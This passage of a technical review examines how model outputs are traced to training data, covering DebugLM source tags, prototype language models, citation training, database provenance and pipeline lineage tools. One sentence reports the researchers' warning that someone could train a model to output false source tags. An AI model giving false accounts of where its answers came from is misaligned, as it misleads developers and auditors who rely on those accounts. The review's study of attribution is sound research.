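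For comparison, they trained the same models without tags and used outside methods to sort the answers by dataset. One of these was a separate classifier with a billion parameters. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

| Method | TruthfulQA | WMDP | Average of all five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 15.24% | 0.00% | 58.04% |
| Text embeddings (SBERT) | 60.98% | 100.00% | 90.89% |
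| Word overlap (ROUGE-L) | 81.10% | 100.00% | 94.40% |
| DebugLM | 84.76% | 100.00% | 95.89% |
| Separate classifier | 92.07% | 100.00% | 97.95% |

DebugLM took 1.46 seconds per question, slightly less than the 1.56 seconds for an ordinary answer plus the classifier. The Llama version's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 52.1%, compared with 58.6% for the original model. The drop for Qwen was much smaller, from 70.1% to 68.7%. The researchers did not report MMLU results for the untagged versions, so some or all of these drops may come from the extra training rather than the tags.

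The debug token also slightly changes the wording of the answers. For Llama, answers with and without it had a word-overlap score of about 87%. A developer who uses the token to explain an answer a user has already received may therefore get the tag for a slightly different answer.

### What does a correct tag prove?

The separate classifier is given only the text of the answer, yet it identifies the dataset slightly more often than DebugLM does. High accuracy on this test therefore can't show that a tag reflects how the model arrived at its answer. The datasets differ in subject and style, so an answer about symptoms looks like it came from ChatDoctor whoever wrote it. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) found that even general web datasets leave recognisable traces. A classifier trained to tell three of them apart could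 also identify which one a model was trained on from that model's text.

In reply, Mo and colleagues converted ChatDoctor and TruthfulQA questions to two-option multiple choice and told the model to answer with a single letter. DebugLM still usually gave the right tag, while the outside methods did far worse, falling to nearly 0% on TruthfulQA. The researchers conclude that the model has learned a real link between knowledge and its source.

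The test does rule out the shortcut of going by the answer's format, because WMDP was the only multiple-choice dataset in training and a model that relied on format would have chosen the WMDP tag. But the outside methods received only a single-letter answer, without the question, and the only single-letter answers in their training data came from WMDP. DebugLM had the full question, and a question about symptoms is still recognisably medical when it comes with two options. To make the comparison fair, the researchers would have to give the classifier the question too.

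A test with two sources has a similar weakness. The researchers trained the model on separately tagged facts, then asked questions that required two of them. They sampled ten answers to each question and counted a success if both correct tags appeared at least once, with no penalty for wrong tags. Llama succeeded 99.6% of the time, although only 30% of its answers were correct. The tags were usually right even when the answer was wrong, which suggests they depend more on the question's subject than on what the model recalled.

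The WMDP results give the clearest reason for doubt. Qwen-3-8B answered 77.1% of the test questions correctly before any of this training and 78.2% afterwards, so it must have answered at least 55% correctly both times. It probably learned many of those answers during its original pretraining, which has no tag, but DebugLM gave every question the WMDP tag. The tag correctly identifies the dataset each question belongs to, but training on that dataset may have made no difference to the answer.

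Retraining could settle whether DebugLM's tags identify the causes of its answers. With only five datasets, one could repeat both training stages with each dataset left out in turn, and measure how much less likely the original answer becomes. If a tag identifies a cause, removing the tagged dataset should usually have the largest effect. Five random seeds for the full data and for each removal would take 30 training runs, far fewer than tests of single examples need. The most informative questions would be those the model could already answer and those whose answers appear in two datasets; for the latter, one would also have to remove both datasets together. A classifier given the question and answer can learn which datasets contain a fact, but not whether this model's answer depended on them. If the tags predicted the effects of removal better than such a classifier, they would contain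 information about the model's training.

Mo and colleagues also trained the model to refuse questions from a chosen dataset. When a developer puts that dataset's tag after the debug token, the model refuses nearly all questions from that dataset and almost none from the other four. This could be a quick way to block a harmful topic. But the model only has to recognise the kind of question, and whatever it learned from the dataset stays in its weights, so the refusals are not evidence about causes either. The researchers also warn that someone could train a model to output false tags.

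### Making the source part of the prediction

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* sets a condition called nativeness, under which anything an explanation of a model's output points to must be part of the computation that produced the output. Neither DebugLM nor the two-branch provenance network meets this condition, because DebugLM's tag comes after the answer and the network computes the index separately from the class.

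Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, present a design called PRISM that comes closer. It predicts each token by combining prototypes, which are learned lists of numbers. Training pulls each prototype towards a group of similar tokens in the training data. The model's scores for the next token are

W r + Σ aᵢ W pᵢ

where pᵢ is a prototype, aᵢ is how strongly the current text activates it, W converts internal values into token scores, and r is whatever the prototypes fail to capture. Anyone with access to the model can set one aᵢ to zero and see how the prediction changes, without retraining.

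This shows that a prototype mattered. To find the training texts that shaped it, Ley and colleagues then use influence functions restricted to the prototypes. On a model with 124 million parameters, this was 470 times faster than EK-FAC. The two methods' rankings overlapped substantially, though the researchers do not treat EK-FAC as the true answer. The largest PRISM model has 1.6 billion parameters, and average benchmark accuracy stayed within 2.5 percentage points of comparable ordinary models.

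### Datasets, documents or examples?

Mo and colleagues chose datasets because developers usually check, reweight or remove data a dataset at a time, and because many behaviours come from a whole dataset rather than a few examples. Removing a dataset should also have a larger effect than removing one example, which makes the answer easier to check. However, how informative the answer is depends on how the data is divided. Naming a general web crawl rules out very little. For application 48, a tag for a portfolio of old loans might help the lender decide whether to keep using that portfolio, but it would not identify the row with the filled-in income.

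Mo and colleagues tested finer tags, one for each of 199 invented authors in TOFU. DebugLM identified these authors better than the outside methods, which were again given only the answers. Whether this would work for millions of overlapping sources is an open question.

Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, trained a model to cite individual documents. They used 100,000 short documents about invented people and put an identifier after every sentence. When the model answered a new question correctly, its first citation was right 47.3% of the time. Each fact appeared in only one document, so a correct citation pointed to the only place in that collection where the model could have learned it. Documents that contained more facts were harder to cite.

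In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to cite documents by title. Adding the title to each document worked poorly on its own, so they also generated questions and answers that linked facts to titles. In a test on fictional documents, the model gave the right title 95.2% of the time from the full text, but only 54.2% of the time from a question and its own answer. Without the generated questions and answers, repeating the documents more often in training raised accuracy from the full text from 27.0% to 74.6%, but lowered accuracy from a question and answer from 7.8% to 6.0%. Similarly, a provenance network's near-perfect index accuracy on training images may be a poor guide to how well it handles new ones.

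The model was not just guessing from the titles, since the correct title ranked only 208th out of 6,822 on average in similarity to the question and answer. But in the long-answer tests, Huang and colleagues count a citation as correct if the document supports the statement, even if the model learned the fact from another page. Such a citation lets a reader check the statement, but explaining why the model made it requires evidence of which documents influenced the model.

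A developer could combine the two levels by using a tag to choose a dataset and then scoring the examples in it with a method applied after training. Berdoz and colleagues' method can score pieces of data of any size, so it would suit both steps. But if the tag only reflects the subject of the question, the search will start in the wrong dataset whenever the model learned the answer from a different one.

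## How is a training example traced back to the raw data?

An influence score or a source tag identifies a training example in the form the model received, which can differ from the raw data. Before training, a script may have merged two files, dropped some rows, filled in gaps and turned words into numbers. Tracing the example back means finding which earlier items each step used.

Database researchers first studied this problem for query results. Peter Buneman, Sanjeev Khanna and Wang-Chiew Tan described why- and where-provenance in 2001, and Todd Green, Grigoris Karvounarakis and Val Tannen introduced provenance polynomials, a form of how-provenance, in 2007.

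### Why, where and how

Suppose a hospital is preparing data for a model that predicts readmission. It has one table of patients and another of laboratory results, with these records for patient 17:

| Record | Table | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| p1 | Patients | patient 17, age 62 |
| l1 | Laboratory | patient 17, glucose high, 3 March |
| l2 | Laboratory | patient 17, glucose high, 9 June |

A script joins the tables on the patient number, drops the dates and merges identical rows. This leaves one training row: patient 17, age 62, glucose high. The script could have built this row from p1 and l1, or from p1 and l2.

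Why-provenance lists the sets of records that would each be enough to produce the row. Database researchers call each set a witness, and the witnesses here are {p1, l1} and {p1, l2}.

Where-provenance identifies the cells that a single value came from. The age of 62 came from the age cell of p1, and "high" came from the result cells of l1 and l2. The where-provenance of the age includes no laboratory record, even though the row would not exist without one.

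How-provenance describes how the records combined. For this row it is the polynomial

p1·l1 + p1·l2

Multiplication means that the script used two records together, and addition means that either combination would have produced the row. To see what happens when someone deletes a record, replace it with 0:

- Without l1, the polynomial becomes p1·0 + p1·l2 = p1·l2, so the row survives.
- Without p1, it becomes 0·l1 + 0·l2 = 0, so the row disappears.

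Replacing every record in the polynomial with 1 gives 2, the number of ways to build the row. Polynomials can also include details that witnesses leave out. For example, if a script joined the patient table to itself, p1 could appear as p1², while a witness would list it only once.

If only l1 is removed from the raw data, the training row does not change. Given the same random seed, the model does not change either, so l1 has no influence on any prediction. This is the overdetermination problem again, one stage earlier. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility for the row's existence would be 1 for p1 and 1/2 for each laboratory record.

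This depends on the script merging identical rows. Many Python scripts use the pandas library, whose join keeps a separate row for each pairing, as Belhajjame, Mezrioui and Zhao (2025) point out in *In-Memory Indexing and Querying of Provenance in Data Preparation Pipelines*. Without the merging step, the hospital would have two identical training rows, p1·l1 and p1·l2. Deleting l1 would then remove one row and halve patient 17's weight in training.

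*Messy Code Makes Managing ML Pipelines Difficult?* (2024) presents Lester, a system that keeps each row's polynomial in a hidden column and updates it at every filter or join. When Lester encodes the table as a matrix of numbers, it records which matrix columns came from which table column. The standard polynomials don't cover calculations such as a median, where deleting one record changes a value in another row rather than removing a row.

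### What lineage does each preparation step create?

Chapman, Lauro and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Better Insights of Data Science Pipelines with Fine-grained Provenance*, cover a wider range of steps by writing a template for each kind. In their PROV graphs, every cell of a table is an entity and every step is an activity. They illustrate the steps with a small customer table:

| Row | Gender | Age | Zip |
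|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F | 24 | 98567 |
| 2 | M | 28 | missing |
| 3 | C | missing | 32768 |
| 4 | F | 44 | 32768 |

These are the main rules:

| Step | Example | Lineage |
|---|---|---|
| Filter rows | Keep people under 30 | Surviving cells stay the same; the record marks every cell in the other rows as deleted by this step |
| Drop a column | Remove Zip | The record marks every cell in the column as deleted |
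| Join | Add names from another table | Each cell comes from the matching cell in one of the two tables |
| Append | Put one table below another | Each cell comes from its original; blanks in columns that one table lacks have no source |
| Add a column | Label each person young or adult | Each label comes from the age in the same row |
| One-hot encode | Replace Gender with a 0-or-1 column for each category | Each 0 or 1 comes from the gender in the same row |
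| Add summary rows | Average age for each gender | Each average comes from all the ages in its group |
| Fill missing values | Use the most common zip code | Each value comes from the whole column |

For a join, the graph also shows that the step used the key columns to match the rows. For example, a customer's name derives from the name in the other table, and the join used the customer number to find it.

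The provenance graph includes deletions, so a user can look up which step removed a record. Influence scores can't show this because they cover only the rows that reached training. If a filter had removed the twenty children missing from Koh and Liang's hospital data, a user could find that filter in the graph.

Augmentation can also add rows, for example by copying rare cases or changing them slightly. A copy derives from its original. For altered copies, Belhajjame and colleagues record the original wherever they can establish a clear match, which may not be possible for a fully synthetic row.

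Summary rows make lineage less specific. If a later step compares each customer with the average for their gender, the result depends on everyone in that group. Chapman and colleagues call this a "provenance bottleneck". If there is only one group, every later value that uses the average depends on every row.

### The fan-out problem

Filling in missing values has the same effect. Row 3 of the customer table has no age, and the recorded ages are 24, 28 and 44, so a script that uses the median would fill in 28. This matches the age in row 2, but the median depends on all three recorded ages. It would be 36 without the 24, 34 without the 28, and 26 without the 44. The exact lineage of the filled-in age is therefore every recorded age in the column.

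Now suppose the lender has 100,000 past loans, 5,000 of them with no income on file. Each filled-in income depends on the 95,000 recorded incomes, which makes 475 million links for one column. Chapman and colleagues' software compares the column before and after the step, so it can't identify which values went into the calculation. Its default rule therefore links every value in the new column, including those that didn't change, to every value in the old one, which would make 10 billion links for the lender.

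A graph can link all the old values to the step and the step to all the new ones, instead of linking every old value to every new one. This takes at most 200,000 links here. Chapman and colleagues' record of one filling step on a table of 390,978 rows took up 15 MB, or about 38 bytes per row, so their software can't have written out every pair.

Even if storage is no problem, a list of 95,000 loans does little to explain where an income came from, because most of those loans hardly affect it individually. For example, changing the 44 in the customer table to 90 would leave the median at 28. It would be more useful to tell the lender that the income was missing and that the script filled it in with the median of the recorded incomes.

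In the Titanic demonstration by Missier and colleagues, the graph for one influential passenger shows a missing age, a filling step labelled with the median and the new age, but no other passenger's age. The graph is easy to read, but a user who found a mistake in one recorded age could not use it to find the filled-in ages that the mistake may have changed.

Belhajjame and colleagues link a filled-in value only to the empty cell it replaced. But they label the step that filled it in "contextual", meaning that its result depends on the whole table, and keep a copy of the table from before that step. Their software can then recalculate the value when someone asks about it.

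Fan-out also makes it harder to say what would have happened without a particular loan. Leave-one-out retraining on the prepared table doesn't change the filled-in incomes, but removing the loan from the raw file and rerunning the script could slightly change all 5,000 of them.

### How does software record lineage?

Herschel and colleagues rank kinds of provenance by how much information the recording system has about the process. If it has only a program's inputs, outputs and settings, it can provide little information about individual rows. Tracing single data items requires steps with a precise meaning, such as a database join. Preparation scripts are harder to trace because they mix such steps with arbitrary code.

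One solution is for the tools that process the data to record its lineage. Perm, a system for the PostgreSQL database, rewrites each query so that the results include their sources. In *Fine-grained Provenance for High-quality Data Science*, Chapman, Missier and colleagues (2021) at first asked analysts working in Python to add a recording command by hand wherever they wanted lineage.

mlinspect removes that work by intercepting a script's calls to common data libraries. It follows whole rows and is mainly for checking whether a step has changed the make-up of the data, such as the share of women. This approach depends on the details of libraries that keep changing, and Belhajjame and colleagues could not get mlinspect to run with Python 3.13.2.

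The 2023 system by Chapman and colleagues instead compares each table before and after a step. An analyst adds two lines at the start of a script to say which tables to track. The software then works out what kind of step took place:

1. If the table has fewer rows, the step was a filter.
2. If it has more columns, the step added features.
3. If it has fewer missing values, the step filled gaps.
4. If other values in a column have changed, the software assumes that each new value came from the old value in the same cell.

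One-hot encoding takes two commands, one to add the new columns and one to delete the old column. The software keeps track of the added columns until the next command. If that command deletes a column, the software treats the new columns as derived from the deleted one.

This method works even for functions that are new to the software, but it can miss some links and assume others. For example, rescaling ages to run from 0 to 1 uses the lowest and highest ages in the column, but the software links each new value only to its old one. It also misses links when a method fills gaps in one column using several others. For an analyst's custom function, the software can detect which rows changed but not which inputs caused the change, so it treats all the inputs as causes.

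Joins are slow to reconstruct by comparison. In early tests, searching both input tables took 0.07 seconds for each row of the result, so 390,000 rows would take more than seven hours. Chapman and colleagues sped this up with hashes, short codes calculated from the contents of a row. The software splits each joined row into its parts from the two tables and looks up the hash of each part. But identical input rows have the same hash, so the software can't identify which one the join used from the contents alone. Belhajjame and colleagues avoid this by numbering the rows before a join.

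Vamsa analyzes the script without observing how the data changes. It looks up each command in a knowledge base that describes what the command does. According to Chapman and colleagues, its coverage ranged from about 74% to 97% in its developers' tests. It can detect whether a script uses a column, but it doesn't track changes to individual values. For the lender, it might show that the script fills in missing incomes, but not which loan records were missing one.

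*PROLIT* (Lazzaro, Lazzaro and colleagues, 2025) adds a language model to the comparison method. The model rewrites an analyst's pandas script in a standard form, divides it into steps and describes each one in plain words. PROLIT then runs the rewritten script, records the data that goes into and comes out of each step, and derives the lineage from that data. *PROXAI* (2026), a tool for finding faults in pipelines, uses the same approach.

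Lester also uses a language model, GPT-4, to rewrite messy code, but into a more restricted form for which Lester can calculate polynomials. With either tool, the language model could change what the script does, and the lineage would then describe a different pipeline from the one that produced the training data. An analyst can check for this by running the original and rewritten scripts on the same raw data and comparing the final tables.

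### What does the record cost?

Chapman and colleagues tested their software on a laptop with three pipelines. The German Credit pipeline predicts whether someone is a good candidate for a loan, COMPAS predicts reoffending, and Census predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. Belhajjame and colleagues later used the same pipelines to compare that software with their own in-memory index, which records rows and columns rather than cells.

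| Pipeline | Rows | Time to record cells | Cell record on disk | Cell record in memory | Row-and-column index in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | 1.8 s | 20 MB | 187 MB | 0.36 MB |
| COMPAS | 7,214 | 1.4 s | 71 MB | 219 MB | 3.5 MB |
| Census | 32,561 | 28 s | 1,040 MB | 4,012 MB | 10.4 MB |

The first two measurements come from Chapman and colleagues and the last two from Belhajjame and colleagues. On the Census data, the index used about 1/400 as much memory as the cell record. Part of this difference comes from how the software holds the cell record in memory, but the index is also about 1/100 of the size Chapman and colleagues report for storage on disk. Building the index took less than two seconds for each pipeline.

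Cell records grow quickly because one command can create or delete millions of cells. In the Census pipeline, one-hot encoding seven columns adds 90 columns to a table of 32,561 rows, so the software has to record about 2.9 million new cells, three quarters of all the cells in the graph. In the COMPAS pipeline, the analyst's first step drops 44 of the 53 columns, and about 90% of the cells in the graph are there only because this step deleted them.

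The index stores which input rows produced each output row. For steps that need it, the index also stores a short code for the columns, so it doesn't need a separate entry for each cell. For example, if a step adds two columns to a four-column table, the code 101011 means that the first and third columns produced the new fifth and sixth. To trace the fifth value in row 500, the software combines the row record with the code and returns the first and third values in row 500.

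This shortcut assumes that a step treats every row alike. Suppose the lender's script takes income from a tax return if there is one and from the application form otherwise. The column code would list both sources for every loan, so it couldn't show which one supplied a particular income. A cell-level record could show this, but only if the recording method captured which source the script used for each row.

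As Chapman and colleagues describe them, the three pipelines also leave out the hardest case for the index, which is filling in missing values with a median or another value calculated from the column. The index would have to keep a copy of the table from before that step, so it could use much more memory than in these tests.

The practical difference is greatest for large joins. For two tables of about 600,000 and 650,000 rows, the index took up 3.6 MB and the cell record took up 1.78 GB. For tables of 2.4 million and 2.6 million rows, the index took up 14.6 MB, while Belhajjame and colleagues could not get the cell-level software to process the join.

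Tracing one row through the finished index takes milliseconds, even if the software has to recalculate an intermediate value. Row-and-column lineage will often be enough for someone who starts from a few influential training examples, because they can rerun the relevant steps for just those rows if they have kept the code and input data. Cell-level records are more useful for finding exactly when a particular value changed.

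PROLIT lets the user choose the level of detail. It can record only a few sample rows for each step, or show the steps and columns without any individual values. A sample is enough to understand what the script generally does, but it may leave out the influential loan.

### What never enters the record?

All these tools start with the data a script loads. If an employee opens the loan file in a spreadsheet beforehand and corrects an income, the tool treats the corrected number as raw data. Comparing the file with an older copy would reveal the change, but not who made it or why. A PROV graph can record a manual correction as an activity and name the person responsible, but somebody has to enter this information.

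There can be gaps within a script too. Chapman and colleagues' software tracks only the tables the analyst chooses. The analyst can also pause tracking while several commands run, and the software then treats their combined effect as one step. This keeps the graph small but hides any intermediate values. The software handles only two-dimensional tables, so it would not show how someone cropped a training image or split a web page into passages for a language model.

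Data from another organisation usually arrives without a detailed history. If the lender's records of past loans include credit scores bought from a supplier, for example, the lender can trace those scores only as far as the supplier, unless the supplier shares its own records. The supplier may have filled a gap in a borrower's history with a median before calculating the score, and the lender couldn't tell this from the score alone.

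## What do systematic reviews of provenance tracking in machine learning pipelines show?

Most tools for tracking machine learning pipelines record whole datasets, training runs and finished models, and only a few record individual rows and cells. Several groups have reviewed this work, partly to find out whether such records can help explain what a model does.

A systematic review follows a written procedure that someone else could repeat. The researchers fix a question, name the databases and search terms, set rules for including papers, and report how many papers were left after each step. Many reviews also grade the quality of the evidence. An ordinary survey may reflect just as much knowledge of the field, but readers can't check what the writer missed or chose to leave out.

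### 426 publications on provenance and AI

Kale, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Provenance documentation to enable explainable and trustworthy AI*, reviewed research on provenance and its connection to explaining AI. On 30 August 2021 they searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for work whose title, abstract or keywords contained "provenance" and at least one of these terms: machine learning, artificial intelligence, explainable AI, explainable artificial intelligence, or trustworthy AI. The search found 426 publications from 2010 to 2020.

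Kale and colleagues analysed all 426 papers statistically, by year, subject and keyword. For the written review, they checked titles, abstracts and keywords for relevance, then found more papers by following references and citations (snowballing). They favoured highly cited papers and papers they judged to be of high quality, and did not try to cover everything. They also added other publications that gave good definitions or described successful applications.

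They don't say how many papers they excluded or how many they read in full. The statistics therefore cover 426 papers, but the conclusions about provenance rest on an unknown number. Choosing papers by citations also favours older work, since a paper from late 2020 had less than a year to collect citations before the search.

The number of publications per year grew rapidly from 2016. Kale and colleagues take this as a sign of increasing attention to provenance, explainable AI and trustworthy AI, but machine learning research as a whole was also growing. Suppose one machine learning paper in a thousand mentions provenance. If the total rises from 50,000 to 200,000 papers a year, the number that mention provenance rises from 50 to 200 without any increase in researchers' interest. To rule this out, the review would have needed to report provenance papers as a share of all machine learning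 papers.

Another problem is that a paper could qualify for the search without saying anything about explanation. Any paper that contains "explainable artificial intelligence" also contains "artificial intelligence", so the longer term adds no papers. The terms "explainable AI" and "trustworthy AI" add only papers that never spell out "artificial intelligence" or mention machine learning. In practice, the search was for provenance together with machine learning or AI.

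In a separate search, Kale and colleagues found 772 publications from 2017 to 2020 that mentioned explainable or trustworthy AI. They don't report how many of these also mentioned provenance, which would have shown more directly how often researchers connect the two.

### What do the keywords show?

Kale and colleagues also drew a network showing which of the 15 most common author keywords appeared together. The keywords fell into four clusters. "Provenance" and "machine learning" were the most frequent and were closely connected. This is to be expected, because the search required "provenance" and at least one of five other terms, including "machine learning".

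Even without that problem, keywords that occur together would show only that a paper discusses both subjects. For example, the review mentions a method that uses machine learning to generate provenance information from application data and logs. A paper about this method would strengthen the link between the two keywords, but it would not address whether provenance can explain machine learning.

"Provenance" has other meanings. In geology, the provenance of a sediment is the rock or region it came from. A paper about a classifier that identifies this region from mineral grains would match the search, since the search terms don't exclude it. About a quarter of the 426 publications came from fields other than computer science and mathematics, including Earth and planetary sciences. Kale and colleagues conclude that explainable AI and provenance have received attention in those fields too. Some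 of these papers probably concern data provenance, since the review describes several data provenance tools for climate and earth science, but the published counts don't separate the two meanings.

The tool descriptions are more useful than the statistics. MetaClip records how climate researchers produced a map or chart and stores the record in the image file. A reader can load the image into a web page and click through a graph of the steps. ModelDB automatically saves the preparation steps, settings and quality scores behind each model. Both tools can show how a result was produced, but neither description includes a way to find which training examples affected a particular prediction.

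Kale and colleagues conclude that explaining a finished model with methods such as SHAP and LIME is not enough, and that provenance complements those methods. This is plausible, because SHAP might show that income raised the lender's estimate for application 48, but only a provenance record could show where the income figure came from. However, the review supports this conclusion mostly with other researchers' proposals and descriptions of software, not with experiments that compare explanations with and without provenance. Kale and colleagues also acknowledge that provenance "cannot immediately determine the cause of a bias or error", though it can help people trace the steps and find a likely cause.

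The search ends in 2020, so it also misses most of the work on tracing language models' outputs to their training data, as well as the later tools for recording cells and rows.

### What can 64 systems record?

In *Management of Machine Learning Lifecycle Artifacts*, Schlegel and Sattler (2022) reviewed software rather than research topics. An artifact is anything a pipeline step uses or produces, such as a dataset, model, list of settings or log file. They searched four academic databases for publications, and Google and Google Scholar for web pages, documentation and source code. After following the references back one step, they had identified 64 systems.

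Schlegel and Sattler don't say how many search results they went through, so a reader can't tell how selective they were. But their method suits their question better than keyword counts suit Kale and colleagues' question, because anyone can check whether a named system has a particular feature. They took the features from publications and documentation, and don't report testing the systems themselves. Their totals are not entirely consistent. For instance, they count 35 systems with free licences and "the remaining 32" without, which makes 67.

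| What the system supports | Share of the 64 systems |
|---|---|
| Saving or logging artifacts | More than 90% |
| Models as artifacts | 92% |
| Datasets, labels or features as artifacts | 80% |
| Code, settings files or software environments as artifacts | About 50% |
| Tracing lineage | 52% |
| Tracing provenance | 17% |

Schlegel and Sattler define lineage as a record of which inputs led to which outputs. Provenance also includes the operations that turned the inputs into the outputs. By these definitions, about 33 of the systems could show the lender that a model came from a particular table of past loans. Only about 11 could also show which operations produced the table and the model.

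The low figure for code also matters. Even if a record shows that a script filled in missing incomes, the lender can't rerun the script or check which rule it used unless someone kept that version.

The systems fall into five groups according to what they mainly manage: the whole life of a model (17 systems), pipelines (13), experiments (13), models (14), and datasets and features (7). The first group includes MLflow, a widely used open-source tool, and cloud services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The datasets and features group includes Chapman and colleagues' library for fine-grained provenance.

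The review also covers systems that large companies built for their own production pipelines, including Airbnb's Bighead, Uber's Michelangelo, LinkedIn's Pro-ML, Facebook's FBLearner Flow and Apple's MLdp. The descriptions show what these systems are for, but only a study of the records could show how often engineers skip a recording step, or how many of a company's models someone could trace back to their data a year later.

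The list is also several years old. *Workflow Cards* (2026) cites newer tools, such as DLProv, for deep learning, and PROV-AGENT, which tracks the interactions of AI agents.

### Newer reviews

In *Tracing the Data Trail*, Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) systematically reviewed research on provenance, transparency and traceability in language models. Their Scopus search covered January 2016 to March 2025 and returned 129 results. They report replacing 13 complete conference proceedings with ten individual papers, then removing 34 papers as irrelevant. That should leave 92 papers, but they report 95. The difference is too small to affect the conclusions, but a reader trying to repeat the selection would not know which three papers to add.

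A paper qualified for the review if it dealt with data use with language models, generating data for or by language models, or data provenance in machine learning. The first two criteria let in much work that has little to do with tracing an output, including studies of medical text search, grading tutors' answers and identifying who wrote malicious software among the 95 papers.

Hohensinner and colleagues do make a useful distinction between two ways of attaching sources to a generated answer. Some systems first retrieve documents and then give them to the model along with the question, so a record exists of what the model received. Others search for supporting documents after the model has answered. The second approach, they argue, does not genuinely trace the answer to its sources but only simulates doing so. (The first approach has a limit too, because a model can receive a document and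 still answer from what it learned in training.)

They also describe an audit of more than 1,800 text datasets by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, which found that many public datasets don't have a clearly specified licence. A developer who downloads one of these datasets also lacks that information, just as the lender lacks information about the credit scores it buys from a supplier.

The meanings of "provenance" and "lineage" vary between these reviews. Hohensinner and colleagues use "provenance" for where data came from and "lineage" for how it changed over time. Schlegel and Sattler include the operations that changed the data in provenance, and say that a simple lineage record omits them. A tool that lists a model's source files but not the processing steps would therefore offer provenance by Hohensinner and colleagues' definition, but only lineage by Schlegel and Sattler's. Counts of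 tools with "provenance" are comparable only if the reviews define it in the same way.

*The role of explainability throughout the MLOps lifecycle* (2026) reviews 219 papers from 2020 to 2025 on how people use explanations in machine learning operations (MLOps), the work of building, deploying and maintaining models. It is a scoping review, which maps a broad field and does not formally grade the quality of each study. The researchers searched Google Scholar, read the first ten pages of results for each query, and included only peer-reviewed papers. They acknowledge that Google's changing rankings could make the search hard to repeat.

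Most of the papers dealt with a single stage of the pipeline. Six, for example, were about explaining how software fills in missing values, as it did for the income in the lender's influential loan. But explanations from this stage rarely reached the people who later had to interpret the model's predictions. The review says one of the main gaps is the lack of data lineage to support explanations of later decisions. It also found that systems seldom log explanations in a form that someone could audit.

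This finding fits the other reviews, but the search may have exaggerated the gap. The researchers combined "explainable" and similar words with terms for 19 kinds of task, such as clustering, feature selection and monitoring. Neither provenance nor training data attribution was one of the 19, so the search could easily have missed a paper that connected lineage to explanations.

Older reviews rarely considered explanation. Yogesh Simmhan and colleagues surveyed provenance techniques for scientific data in 2005, when the field was still exploratory, and Herschel and colleagues surveyed provenance in general in 2017. Hohensinner and colleagues compared nine related surveys published between 2005 and 2025 and judged that only one covers explainability. That survey is mainly about how language models can help collect and manage provenance. The nine surveys do not include Kale and colleagues'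 review, which suggests that even people who review this field can miss directly relevant work.

| Review | Question | Search | Selection | Size | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kale and colleagues | How are provenance, explainable AI and trustworthy AI connected? | Scopus, 2010–2020 | Relevance, citations and judged quality | 426 publications counted; number read in full not given | Provenance complements other explanation methods |
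| Schlegel and Sattler | What can systems for managing artifacts do? | Four academic databases, Google and Google Scholar | Relevance to the research questions | 64 systems | 52% offer lineage and 17% provenance |
| Hohensinner and colleagues | What is known about the origins and traceability of language models' data? | Scopus, January 2016 to March 2025 | Any one of three broad topics | 95 publications | Language models don't link their outputs to training data by default |
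| *The role of explainability throughout the MLOps lifecycle* | Where do people use explanations when building and running models? | Google Scholar, 2020–2025 | Peer-reviewed papers that fit one of 19 tasks | 219 papers | Explanations rarely connect one stage to another |

The size of a review doesn't show how strong its evidence is. A reader can learn more about what provenance tools can do from the 64 systems than from the 426 publications, most of which Kale and colleagues may not have read in full.

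### What does a run-level record contain?

Many of the systems in these reviews keep run-level provenance. A run is one execution of a training script, and the record treats each dataset or model as a single item. For the lender, part of such a record might look like this:

model/12 → *wasGeneratedBy* → training_run/12 → *used* → loan_table/3

The lender can record the learning rate, the script version, the final loss and the name of the person who started the run. The record needs only one link to the loan table, whether the table has 1,000 rows or 100,000.

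Run-level software can collect this information in different ways. Belhajjame and colleagues describe Ursprung, which combines operating system notifications with log files and databases to reconstruct which jobs read and changed which files. ProvDB monitors the Unix commands people enter. Both can work without a programmer marking every step, but they track files and commands, so they can't follow a single loan through a script.

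*Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026) lists what a fuller record should include. For data, this is the source, who collected it and when, the rules for including or excluding items, and each preparation step with a name and date. Synthetic data also needs details such as the prompt and random seed. The owl experiment suggests adding the name of the model that generated the data.

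In *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems*, Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore (2025) describe four projects, including their own software, yProv4ML, that apply the W3C's PROV standard to training runs.

PROV-ML is a vocabulary that combines PROV with ML Schema, a standard set of terms for machine learning, and divides the work into data curation, data preparation and learning phases. Software that uses these terms can connect a trained model to the earlier phases. Padovani and colleagues object that the fixed phases don't suit every pipeline.

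ProvLake is software that collects provenance from several workflows and can store it in the PROV-ML form. This is useful when, for instance, one team cleans the data with its own program and another trains the model somewhere else. Schlegel and Sattler put ProvLake in their group for datasets and features, although PROV-ML also has a phase for learning, so a tool's group doesn't show every stage the tool can record.

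MLflow2PROV builds on MLflow, which saves the settings, results and files of each training run in its own format. MLflow2PROV converts these records into a PROV graph and adds information from Git, a system that stores successive versions of code. A developer could use the graph to connect a model to the version of the code that produced it. Schlegel and Sattler published MLflow2PROV in 2023, a year after their survey found that few systems offered provenance.

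yProv4ML is a library that programmers call from their training script. It groups runs into experiments and divides each run into stages such as training, validation and testing. For each run it records three kinds of information:

1. Artifacts are files such as the code, saved copies of the model and the finished model.
2. Parameters are values recorded once, such as the learning rate or the size of the model.
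3. Metrics are values that change during the run, such as the loss, power consumption and use of the graphics processors.

The library treats each item as an output unless the programmer marks it as an input. It saves the record as PROV-JSON, a text format that other PROV software can read. Padovani and colleagues hope this one file will eventually be enough to repeat an experiment, but they acknowledge that it isn't yet.

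They used the library in a study on Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. The task was to train models on about 800,000 small satellite images of the atmosphere. The team planned runs with four model sizes, from 100 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 8 to 128 graphics processors. They could multiply each run's loss by its energy use to look for a good compromise between the two. Run-level records suit this question because it is about whole runs. The records would be much less useful for explaining why a model reconstructed one image badly, since every model in the study would have the same link to the image collection.

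### What does it cost?

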